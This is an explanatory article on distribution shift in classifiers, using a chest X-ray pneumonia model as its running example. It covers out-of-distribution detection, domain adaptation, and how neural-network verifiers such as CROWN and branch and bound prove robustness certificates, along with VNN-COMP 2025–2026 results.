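# Robustness Certificates, Anomaly Detection and Domain Adaptation for Inputs Outside the Training Distribution

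## Inputs outside the training distribution and three ways to respond

A machine-learning model's measured accuracy carries over to new inputs only if they resemble the examples it was trained on. Researchers call a systematic difference between the two a distribution shift. Under such a shift, a model can make many more errors and still assign high confidence to its answers. Three lines of research address this problem. Robustness certificates are proofs that a prediction will not change if the input changes by less than a stated amount. Anomaly detection and the newer, related field of out-of-distribution detection flag unfamiliar inputs so that a person can take over. Domain adaptation refits the model to the environment where it is now used.

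### How a classifier works and what test accuracy measures

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a classifier might sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy". Its input is a vector x of pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 of these values. A neural network passes the vector through a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector from the previous one. An inner layer's vector is called a representation of the image, and its entries are called features. The last layer turns the final representation into one raw score per class, called a logit.

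The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With logits of 2.0 for pneumonia and 0.5 for healthy, the probability of pneumonia is exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(0.5)) = 0.82, which leaves 0.18 for healthy. Only the gap between the logits matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. The probabilities of the listed classes always sum to 1, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "neither", and even a photograph of a dog gets a probability of pneumonia.

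Rajpurkar and colleagues' *CheXNet* (2017) is a real model of roughly this kind, a 121-layer network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs the probability of pneumonia. Its developers trained it on a public collection of 112,120 images. Training adjusts the network's millions of internal weights to lower a number called the training loss. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.20 if the patient has pneumonia and 1.70 if the patient is healthy, so the loss is highest when the model is confident and wrong.

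Developers keep some labelled images out of training and measure test accuracy, the share of these images that the finished model classifies correctly. Test accuracy estimates the model's accuracy on the distribution Pₛ(x, y), the probability that the source of the training data yields image x with correct label y. The data met in use follow a target distribution Pₜ(x, y). If the two distributions are the same, test accuracy is a fair forecast of accuracy in use. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this premise the closed-world assumption and note that most existing models rely on it.

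### What changes when the classifier moves to another hospital

Suppose a company trains the pneumonia classifier on images from hospital A, measures a high test accuracy there, and installs the model at hospital B. Four things are different at hospital B:

- The images carry slight pixel noise.
- A new scanner produces them, with other contrast and other markings.
- A larger share of the patients have pneumonia.
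- Some patients have tuberculosis, which never occurred in the training data.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a real move of this sort. They reproduced CheXNet, trained versions of it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and tested each version on the other site's images. They measured AUC, the probability that a random pneumonia image gets a higher score than a random image without pneumonia. The NIH model's AUC fell from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images, and the Mount Sinai model's fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images. At a third site, in Indiana, neither model did significantly worse than on images from its own site, but Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so the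 test could have missed a real drop.

The same study helps explain such a drop. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so recognising the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone, ignoring the image content, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A model trained on data from both sites scored 0.931 on that set but 0.815 in Indiana, where recognising the hospital didn't help.

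The changes at hospital B belong to different types of shift. In **covariate shift** the inputs change in frequency or appearance, while the right answer for a given input stays the same:

Pₛ(x) ≠ Pₜ(x), but Pₛ(y | x) = Pₜ(y | x).

A new scanner is the standard medical example of covariate shift. According to *RadEdit* (2023), which tests biomedical models on edited images, a change of scanner or imaging protocol affects resolution, contrast, patient positioning and markings on the image. Slight pixel noise is also a covariate shift, but a very small one.

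In **label shift** the classes change in frequency, while the inputs within each class look the same as before:

Pₛ(y) ≠ Pₜ(y), but Pₛ(x | y) = Pₜ(x | y).

If pneumonia looks the same at hospital B as at hospital A but is more common, the model should give the same image a higher probability of pneumonia at B. For example, an image's appearance might be ten times as common among pneumonia patients as among healthy people. Zech and colleagues give two pneumonia prevalences, 1.2% and 34.2%. By Bayes' rule, the image has an 11% probability of pneumonia at the lower prevalence and 84% at the higher one. A model with sensible probabilities for hospital A would therefore miss many pneumonia patients at hospital B.

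**Semantic shift** occurs when inputs belong to none of the model's classes. The tuberculosis patients are an example, since neither "pneumonia" nor "healthy" is right for them. Whether a shift is semantic depends on how the developers defined the classes. If they had named the second class "no pneumonia", it would include tuberculosis, and the arrival of these patients would count as covariate shift.

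Medical authors tend to call label shift "prevalence shift", and Yang and colleagues use "label shift" for the arrival of new classes. The types of shift are also hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose the classifier flagged 10% of patients at hospital A and flags 20% at hospital B. More patients may be sick, or the new scanner's contrast may push healthy lungs over the threshold. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that these two causes can change a model's outputs in similar ways but need different remedies. Lightly recalibrating the outputs often corrects for a change in prevalence, but this assumes that nothing else has shifted.

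The fifth possibility is that the right answer for the same image changes, so that Pₛ(y | x) ≠ Pₜ(y | x). Castro and colleagues' *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this annotation shift and lists annotation policy and the annotators' experience as causes. It probably played a part in the pneumonia study, where Zech and colleagues' labelling software marked a Mount Sinai image as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal rule than the one used for the other two datasets. The images need not look any different, so no method that uses only unlabelled images can detect the shift. Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that the covariate shift assumption is very strong and untestable, which is a safety concern because a system that relies on it can fail silently.

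### Outliers, anomalies, novelties and out-of-distribution inputs

Some authors use "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" interchangeably for unusual inputs, while others draw a distinction, which Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. An anomaly comes from a different distribution than the normal data. An outlier is a rare sample from the normal distribution. A novelty comes from a new region of a normal distribution that is changing. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of the rare LaPerm breed is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. In hospital A's archive, a knee X-ray in the wrong folder would be an anomaly, a patient whose heart lies on the right side would be an outlier, and the first patients with a new model of pacemaker would be novelties.

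An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the source distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from any other. By this definition, the image of the patient with the heart on the right is ID, even though it looks odd, because it came from hospital A's ordinary work. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, likewise note that an input from a sparse region of the training distribution does not indicate that the distribution has shifted. A detector that flags this patient raises a false alarm, at least if its task is to detect OOD inputs, though a radiologist might still find the flag useful.

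Inputs can also come from a different distribution without looking unusual. Under pure label shift, every image from hospital B looks like one that hospital A could have produced. Inspecting one image can't reveal the shift, but counting how often each class appears across several hundred images can.

Ruff and colleagues drop the finer distinction in their own work because the methods for finding points of low probability are essentially the same whatever the points are called. The purposes still differ, since people discard outliers as noise, study anomalies, and update their models for novelties. Purpose also determines whether a detector should flag the new scanner. Yang and colleagues report that most work on OOD detection targets only semantic shift, since a good classifier should still classify inputs correctly when their style changes. They make an exception for high-risk uses such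 as medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want the model to reject any input that departs from the training data.

Researchers also divide semantic shift by how similar the new inputs are to the training data. Near-OOD inputs, such as a chest X-ray showing tuberculosis, share much with it, while far-OOD inputs, such as a photograph of a dog, are plainly different. The boundary is informal, and similarity depends on the level of comparison. Ruff and colleagues observe that a dog with the right fur can be closer to some cat, pixel by pixel, than cats of different breeds are to one another. A detector that compares raw pixels would accept that dog and flag a cat.

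### Adversarial examples and how to measure a small change

Hospital B's pixel noise is random. A much smaller change can do more harm if someone chooses it to make the model fail. An adversarial example is an input the model misclassifies because someone took a correctly classified input and searched for a small change that would cause an error.

Two common measures of how slight a change is are the l2 and l-infinity distances. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The l-infinity distance is the largest change in any one pixel. For example, if a two-pixel image x = (0.50, 0.20) changes to (0.53, 0.24), the pixels change by 0.03 and 0.04. The l2 distance is then √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and the l-infinity distance is 0.04.

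A toy classifier labels an image "pneumonia" whenever the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 is above zero, and "healthy" otherwise. The original image scores −0.20, so its label is "healthy". The change raises the score to +0.05, which flips the label to "pneumonia". A different change of the same l2 length, to (0.54, 0.17), leaves the score at −0.20 because the effects of raising the first pixel and lowering the second cancel out. Whether a change flips the label therefore depends on its direction as well as its size. The shortest l2 change that brings the score to zero is in the direction of the weights (3, 4) and has length 0.20 / 5 = 0.04.

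In a real image, the two measures differ greatly. If each of the 50,176 pixels changes by 0.01, the l-infinity distance is 0.01, while the l2 distance is 0.01 × √50,176 = 2.24. The small contributions from every pixel can all push the score in the same direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are so vulnerable mainly because they are nearly linear, which lets these contributions add up.

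Small changes chosen to mislead a network can reduce its accuracy more than much larger random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest l2 change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong class. On images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. With random noise that had a standard deviation of 1 and left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks trained on entirely separate data.

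Research on the subject began in security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker could alter a file only within a maximum distance of the original, and repeatedly changed it in the direction that lowered the detector's score fastest until the file passed as legitimate. The attack worked on neural networks and on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in image networks and coined the name "adversarial examples". In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considered the problem without an attacker, for models that end up in environments unlike the one they were trained in. It set two goals: the model should often perform well on the new distribution, and it should detect when it is performing badly. Domain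 adaptation pursues the first goal and OOD detection the second. According to Yang and colleagues, the term "OOD detection" dates from 2017.

### Which approach addresses which change

Certification produces a certificate, a radius around a given input within which the prediction provably cannot change. For the toy classifier, this radius is the 0.04 computed above, so an input change with an l2 norm below 0.04 cannot flip the prediction, whether an attacker or a faulty cable causes it.

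Detection means checking whether an input is unlike the training data. A detector scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. The system can then abstain, giving no answer and passing the image to a radiologist.

The aim of adaptation is accuracy on the new data. Engineers adjust the model using images from hospital B, often without labels. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the traditional practice of freezing a model after training, and argue that a fixed model is becoming harder to justify as deployment conditions keep changing.

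| Change at hospital B | Type of shift | Certification | Detection | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight pixel noise | Covariate (small) | Yes, if the noise stays within the radius | Little to flag | Seldom needed |
| New scanner | Covariate | Only if the radius is very large | Can flag it, at the price of many refusals | Yes |
| More patients with pneumonia | Label | No | Not from single images | Yes |
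| Tuberculosis | Semantic | No | Yes | No, if the list of classes stays the same |
| New rule for labelling images | Right answer changes | No | No | Only with new labels |

The scanner row shows how widely the distances differ. If the new machine brightens every pixel by 0.1, which a radiologist would barely notice, the image moves an l2 distance of 22.4. Noise of 0.001 per pixel moves it by 0.224, a hundredth as far. Detection has the opposite problem, because it can be too sensitive to the change of scanner. Zech and colleagues' network could tell the hospitals apart in nearly every image, though it had been trained on images from all of them. A similarly sensitive detector would send almost all of hospital B's patients to the radiologist, including the many whom the classifier would have diagnosed correctly.

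A certificate can give false reassurance when a patient has tuberculosis. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier confidently labels a patient with tuberculosis "healthy", the certificate may well have a large radius, but it proves only that nearby images would get the same wrong label.

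## What a robustness certificate states and how verifiers prove it

For the toy classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5, one division gave the certified radius because a linear score changes at the same rate everywhere. A neural network's score changes at different rates in different places. A proof of robustness has to cover every input near the original one, and there are too many to test one by one. Programs called verifiers therefore compute bounds on the score that hold for all of these inputs at once.

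### Robustness, verifiers and certificates

A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if it assigns the same class to every input within distance ε of x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A robustness certificate applies to a single prediction and depends on the choice of distance. Most verifiers use the l-infinity distance, under which the inputs within ε of an image form a box. Each pixel can change independently by up to ε in either direction.

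A verifier takes a classifier, an input and a radius ε. It returns "robust", a counterexample (an input within distance ε of the original that the classifier assigns to a different class) or "unknown". A verifier is **sound** if it never returns "robust" when a counterexample exists, and **complete** if, given enough time, it never returns "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

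A **certificate** is the radius around an input within which the prediction provably does not change. It can be at most the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where the class changes, and most methods prove a smaller radius. Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have tiny radii.

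Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated radius. A misclassified input doesn't count, even if the verifier certifies the prediction. Suppose the pneumonia classifier gets 90 of 100 labelled X-rays right, and 70 of those 90 predictions are robust at the chosen radius. If the verifier proves 60 of them and runs out of time on the other 10, certified robust accuracy is 60%, a lower bound on the true robust accuracy of 70%. An attack that finds counterexamples for 15 of the 90 correct predictions gives an upper bound of 75%.

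### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), score s = h₂ − h₁.

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The two inputs are measurements that may be negative. The class is "pneumonia" if the score is positive and "healthy" if it is negative. At the input (1, 0.5), the hidden values are 0.5 and 1.5, so the score is 1 and the class is "pneumonia".

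Suppose a tester looks for counterexamples by trying 50 random points within an l-infinity distance of 0.51. The class changes only where x₂ is below zero, which is about 1% of the box. All 50 points would miss this strip about 61% of the time, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the prediction is robust.

Guided attacks search better than random ones. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most lowers the correct class's score relative to the other classes, and returns it to the box whenever it leaves. PGD can still miss counterexamples. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the annual competition for verifiers, contains counterexamples deliberately placed where PGD is unlikely to find them.

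A search can be a poor substitute for proof, as results from the same competition show. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes SobolBox, an entry that samples points, refines the most promising ones and can return "robust" when it finds no violation. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". On 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, SobolBox received credit for 795 supposed proofs under the competition's stricter rule for accepting counterexamples. The winning verifier settled all 1,080 problems and found that the property held in only 433, so at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were wrong.

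Defences built on attacks have the same weakness. Adversarial training fits a network to adversarial examples that an attack generates during training. Brau and colleagues note that this minimises the loss on the worst changes the attack finds, but worse ones may exist. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that followed. Adversarial training countered single-step attacks, researchers developed multi-step attacks, and newer attacks then defeated a later defence called defensive distillation.

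### Interval bounds

The simplest proof method computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs to a linear layer lie within r of a centre c, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where W is the weight matrix, b the bias and |W| the matrix of absolute weights. ReLU then sets any negative endpoint of a range to zero.

At radius 0.2 around (1, 0.5), x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, which lies in [0.1, 0.9], and the second receives x₁ + x₂, which lies in [1.1, 1.9]. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. The score is at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and at most 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. It is always positive, so every input in the box gets the class "pneumonia", and the radius 0.2 is a certificate.

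At radius 0.3, the first neuron's input lies in [−0.1, 1.1], and ReLU turns this range into [0, 1.1]. The second neuron's range is [0.9, 2.1]. The score therefore lies in [−0.2, 2.1]. Because this range includes negative values, the method returns "unknown".

The prediction is nevertheless robust at this radius. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. Where x₁ is smaller than x₂, h₁ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.4 because both inputs are then at least 0.7. The true minimum is therefore 0.4. Interval bounds give a lower value because they combine the smallest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the largest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1.3, and no single input can meet both requirements.

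Every layer of a deep network can add this kind of slack. Cullen and colleagues note that to use such bounds, developers have to train the network with an additional loss that keeps the ranges narrow.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation, used in a method called CROWN, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. On the range from −0.1 to 1.1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−0.1, 0) to (1.1, 1.1). This gives an upper bound on the first neuron:

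h₁ ≤ (1.1 / 1.2) × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1).

The second neuron's input is always positive at this radius, so h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Subtracting the bound on h₁ gives

s ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35, so the score stays positive and 0.3 is also a certificate. Most of the dependence on x₁ has cancelled, and interval bounds can't use that cancellation.

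| Radius | Lowest score by interval bounds | Lowest score by linear bounds | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

For this input, interval bounds certify any radius below 0.25 and linear bounds any radius below about 0.417. The true limit is 0.5, where x₂ can reach zero.

Here the proof needed only an upper line for h₁, because h₁ lowers the score. A neuron that raises the score needs a line below ReLU, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works. The α-CROWN refinement tunes these slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as it can.

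### Branch and bound

At radius 0.45, linear bounds fail although the prediction is robust. The difficulty comes from the first neuron, whose input can be positive or negative. A verifier can split the box into two cases according to this sign and prove each case separately:

- If x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.6.

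Both cases give a positive score, so 0.45 is a certificate. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is inconclusive, and drops every branch it has proved. It stops when no branches remain or when it finds a counterexample.

The bound of 0.6 in the second case is looser than necessary because it uses x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 0.05, which violates the condition that x₁ is smaller than x₂. The β-CROWN method builds this condition into the bound. Since x₁ − x₂ is negative in this branch, adding β(x₁ − x₂) to x₁ + x₂ for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the sum, so the score is at least x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂). With β = 1, this equals 2x₁, which is at least 1.1. Tighter bounds can let the verifier close a branch earlier instead of splitting it again.

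A verifier can also split the inputs. At radius 0.3, interval bounds failed on the whole box, but they succeed if the verifier cuts the range of x₁ at 1.0. In the lower half, h₂ is at least 0.9 and h₁ is at most 0.8, and in the upper half, h₂ is at least 1.2 and h₁ is at most 1.1, so the score is at least 0.1 in both. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger networks. Input splitting makes little progress on images because they have too many pixels.

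Once a branch fixes the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is linear on that branch, and standard optimisation can decide exactly whether the property holds there. Branch and bound can therefore be complete for ReLU networks. A complete verifier can approximate the largest certificate by repeatedly halving an interval. In the example, 0.6 is too large because (1, −0.1) has a score of −0.2. The verifier then proves 0.3 and 0.45, refutes 0.525 and proves 0.4875, which is close to the limit of 0.5.

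### Why complete verification is hard

One undecided neuron gives two branches, so n of them can give 2ⁿ. According to Brau and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but every known method for finding one or ruling them all out can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

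The reason is that a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or not-b or c", where each variable is true (1) or false (0). The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per condition, the network can count the failures. Its inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so additional neurons compute x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. A set of inputs solves the puzzle if the failure count and all of these values are zero. A fast complete verifier could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which computer scientists think is impossible. VNN-COMP 2025 included 100 networks built on this principle, half from puzzles with a solution and half from puzzles without one.

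Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Ten properties specify how the networks should behave over a range of flight situations. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In 2025, with a time limit of 116 seconds per problem, three of the seven ranked verifiers solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

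### What verifiers could solve in 2025 and 2026

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Organisers run the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the best tool's total to 100 and the others in proportion. The main ranking for 2025 added up the scaled scores from 16 benchmarks, for a maximum of 1,600. Another nine benchmarks formed a separate track.

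Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The number of ranked tools grew from seven to thirteen.

| Verifier | Score in 2025 | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 4 | 6 |
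| NNV | 796.4 | 5 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 7 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | – | 2 |

α,β-CROWN combines the two refinements described above and runs them on graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this design of linear bounds with branch and bound. A much simpler entry in 2026, SuperSimple, runs PGD to find counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branching at all. It came ninth, ahead of four tools.

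Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Vibecheck finished second, nine places above nnenum, an established verifier from the same university.

The largest network in the 2025 competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but sizes alone say little about what verifiers can do. These are α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks:

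| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
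| VGG16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

VGG16 looks easier to verify than a vision transformer with 1/2,000 as many parameters. This is partly because some VGG16 problems let only one pixel change, while the transformer problems let every pixel change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. A high share of settled problems doesn't mean the networks are robust, since all 43 settled traffic-sign problems ended in a counterexample.

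The rates also depend on which problems were chosen. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the two small-photograph benchmarks and the transformer benchmark, and left out images whose robustness basic CROWN-style bounds could already prove. Their tool's 64.5% on CIFAR-100 is therefore a success rate on difficult images. But the team had used CROWN in training the CIFAR-100 networks, which should make them easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size.

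Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody can check a bare answer of "robust" this way. The organisers can therefore detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On CIFAR-100 in 2025, NNV returned "robust" for 190 of 200 problems and ranked first on that benchmark under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers had to be wrong. Under a second rule, which tolerated rounding errors of up to one millionth when checking counterexamples, NNV lost 150 points for each of 19 false proofs, and its total fell from 1,900 to −1,140. The errors probably come from NNV's method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

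The organisers changed the rule again for 2026, so that a counterexample must violate the property exactly, in a fixed software environment, to refute another tool's proof. One that misses by up to 0.0001 on the output still earns points. Kaulen and colleagues' long-term goal is more thorough: to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would be particularly useful for a tool like Vibecheck, whose code an AI system wrote.

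### Certified robustness varies between training runs

Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Two networks trained with different seeds usually reach almost the same accuracy, but they can differ greatly in how many of their predictions a verifier can prove robust.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on images of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes per image to prove robustness on the same 100 test images. At an l-infinity radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN proved an average of 54.3% of predictions robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. The standard deviation of accuracy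 was 0.057 points. When they repeated the experiment with networks trained to recognise frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation of the share proved robust was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers that claim improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without reporting confidence intervals, and conclude that many of these improvements are unconvincing. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they trained their networks with ordinary cross-entropy loss, while many of the 11 papers use methods designed to make networks certifiable, whose results might vary less between seeds. They also tested only ten seeds and one architecture, and chose radii at which verification succeeds for some images and fails for others, where differences between networks show up most. Their advice to report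 the spread over several seeds is still sound, since a difference of a few points between two individual networks could easily be due to chance.

A developer could train ten networks and keep the one with the most certificates. To test this approach, Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the digits, the correlation was at least 0.966 at every radius, so choosing the best network would have worked. For the Mars photographs, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. The weaker correlation may come partly from the small samples, because chance alone can shift a share measured on 50 images by about 7 points, which is more than the spread between networks at most radii.

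None of this invalidates an individual certificate. If a sound verifier proves that one network's prediction is robust at one input, the proof holds even if another seed would have produced a less robust network. But when hospital A's supplier retrains the pneumonia classifier with the same data and settings, it can't assume that the new version is as robust as the old one, so it has to run the verifier again.

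### Certified does not mean correct

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates, as researchers usually present them, give users a false sense of security. Their argument has four steps:

1. A certificate is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted class. The true class appears nowhere in the calculation.
2. A model can predict the wrong class, and an attacker can cause it to do so.
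3. A wrong prediction also lies at some distance from the nearest change of class, so a verifier can certify it too.
4. The existence of a certificate therefore doesn't tell the user whether the prediction is right or whether someone has tampered with the input.

The small network illustrates the third step. Suppose an attacker changes the input (1, 0.5) to (1, −0.3), which lowers the score from 1 to −0.6 and changes the class to "healthy". Every input less than 0.3 away from the altered one also gets a negative score, so a complete verifier will certify the false "healthy" label at a radius of, say, 0.29. A user who sees only the altered input has no reason to suspect it.

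A large certified radius is not evidence that an input is familiar, because unfamiliar inputs can get larger certificates than familiar ones. If all the network's training inputs lay between −2 and 2, then (50, 40) would be far outside the training distribution. Its score is 80, and the class doesn't change until x₂ reaches zero, so the certified radius can be almost 40, about eighty times the limit at (1, 0.5).

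The extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input. Cullen and colleagues describe a model that always predicts the same class with a score of 0.75. Every prediction has a certificate of unlimited size because no change to the input can change the class. A pneumonia classifier that always outputs "healthy" would be perfectly robust in this sense but would miss every patient with pneumonia.

Knowing the most an attacker can change an input can help show that an attack didn't alter the predicted class. If the attacker can change an input by at most 0.2, and the altered input has a certificate of 0.2 or more, then the original input must have the same predicted class. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but the argument depends on a limit on the attacker that the certificate can't enforce. In the earlier example, the attacker moved x₂ by 0.8, far more than the radius of 0.29 at the altered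 input. The prediction for the original input could also have been wrong before any attack.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by revealing regions that contain no adversarial examples, which the attacker can then skip. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This protects a model that outsiders can only query, but an attacker who has a copy of the network can compute the certificates by running a verifier on it.

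Researchers don't judge a model by its certificates alone. They also report certified robust accuracy, which counts a prediction only if it is both proved stable and correct according to the label. The constant classifier gets no credit for the patients it misses, so on a test set with equal numbers of healthy and sick patients it scores 50% at every radius, which is no better than guessing. Certified robust accuracy therefore reveals the classifier's failure on the population that supplied the test set. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate measures the distance to an adversarial example in studies where the true class is known.

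The reply doesn't apply to a different population, because certified robust accuracy is an average over the inputs and labels of one distribution. The classifier that always predicts "healthy" is equally stable in every population. But at the two prevalences in Zech and colleagues' study, its certified robust accuracy is 98.8% (at 1.2% prevalence) and 65.8% (at 34.2%).

Even a barely visible brightening from a new scanner can take images far outside the radii that verifiers prove, such as 1/255 per pixel in the transformer benchmark. Proofs about hospital A's test images then don't cover hospital B's. Hospital B can run the verifier on its own images, but without labels it learns only how stable the predictions are. To learn how many are also correct, it needs a radiologist to label a sample of its images, or an assumption about how the two populations differ.

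## Certificates from Lipschitz bounds and from added noise

A verifier must analyse the network separately for each image, which can take minutes. Two other methods produce a radius without a search. The first builds a network whose scores can change only slowly as the input changes, so one pass gives both a prediction and a certificate. The second adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote among the network's predictions. Both usually measure changes to the image by l2 distance.

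### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A function F is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. The toy classifier's score has a constant of 5, the length of its weight vector (3, 4), so dividing by 5 gave its certified radius.

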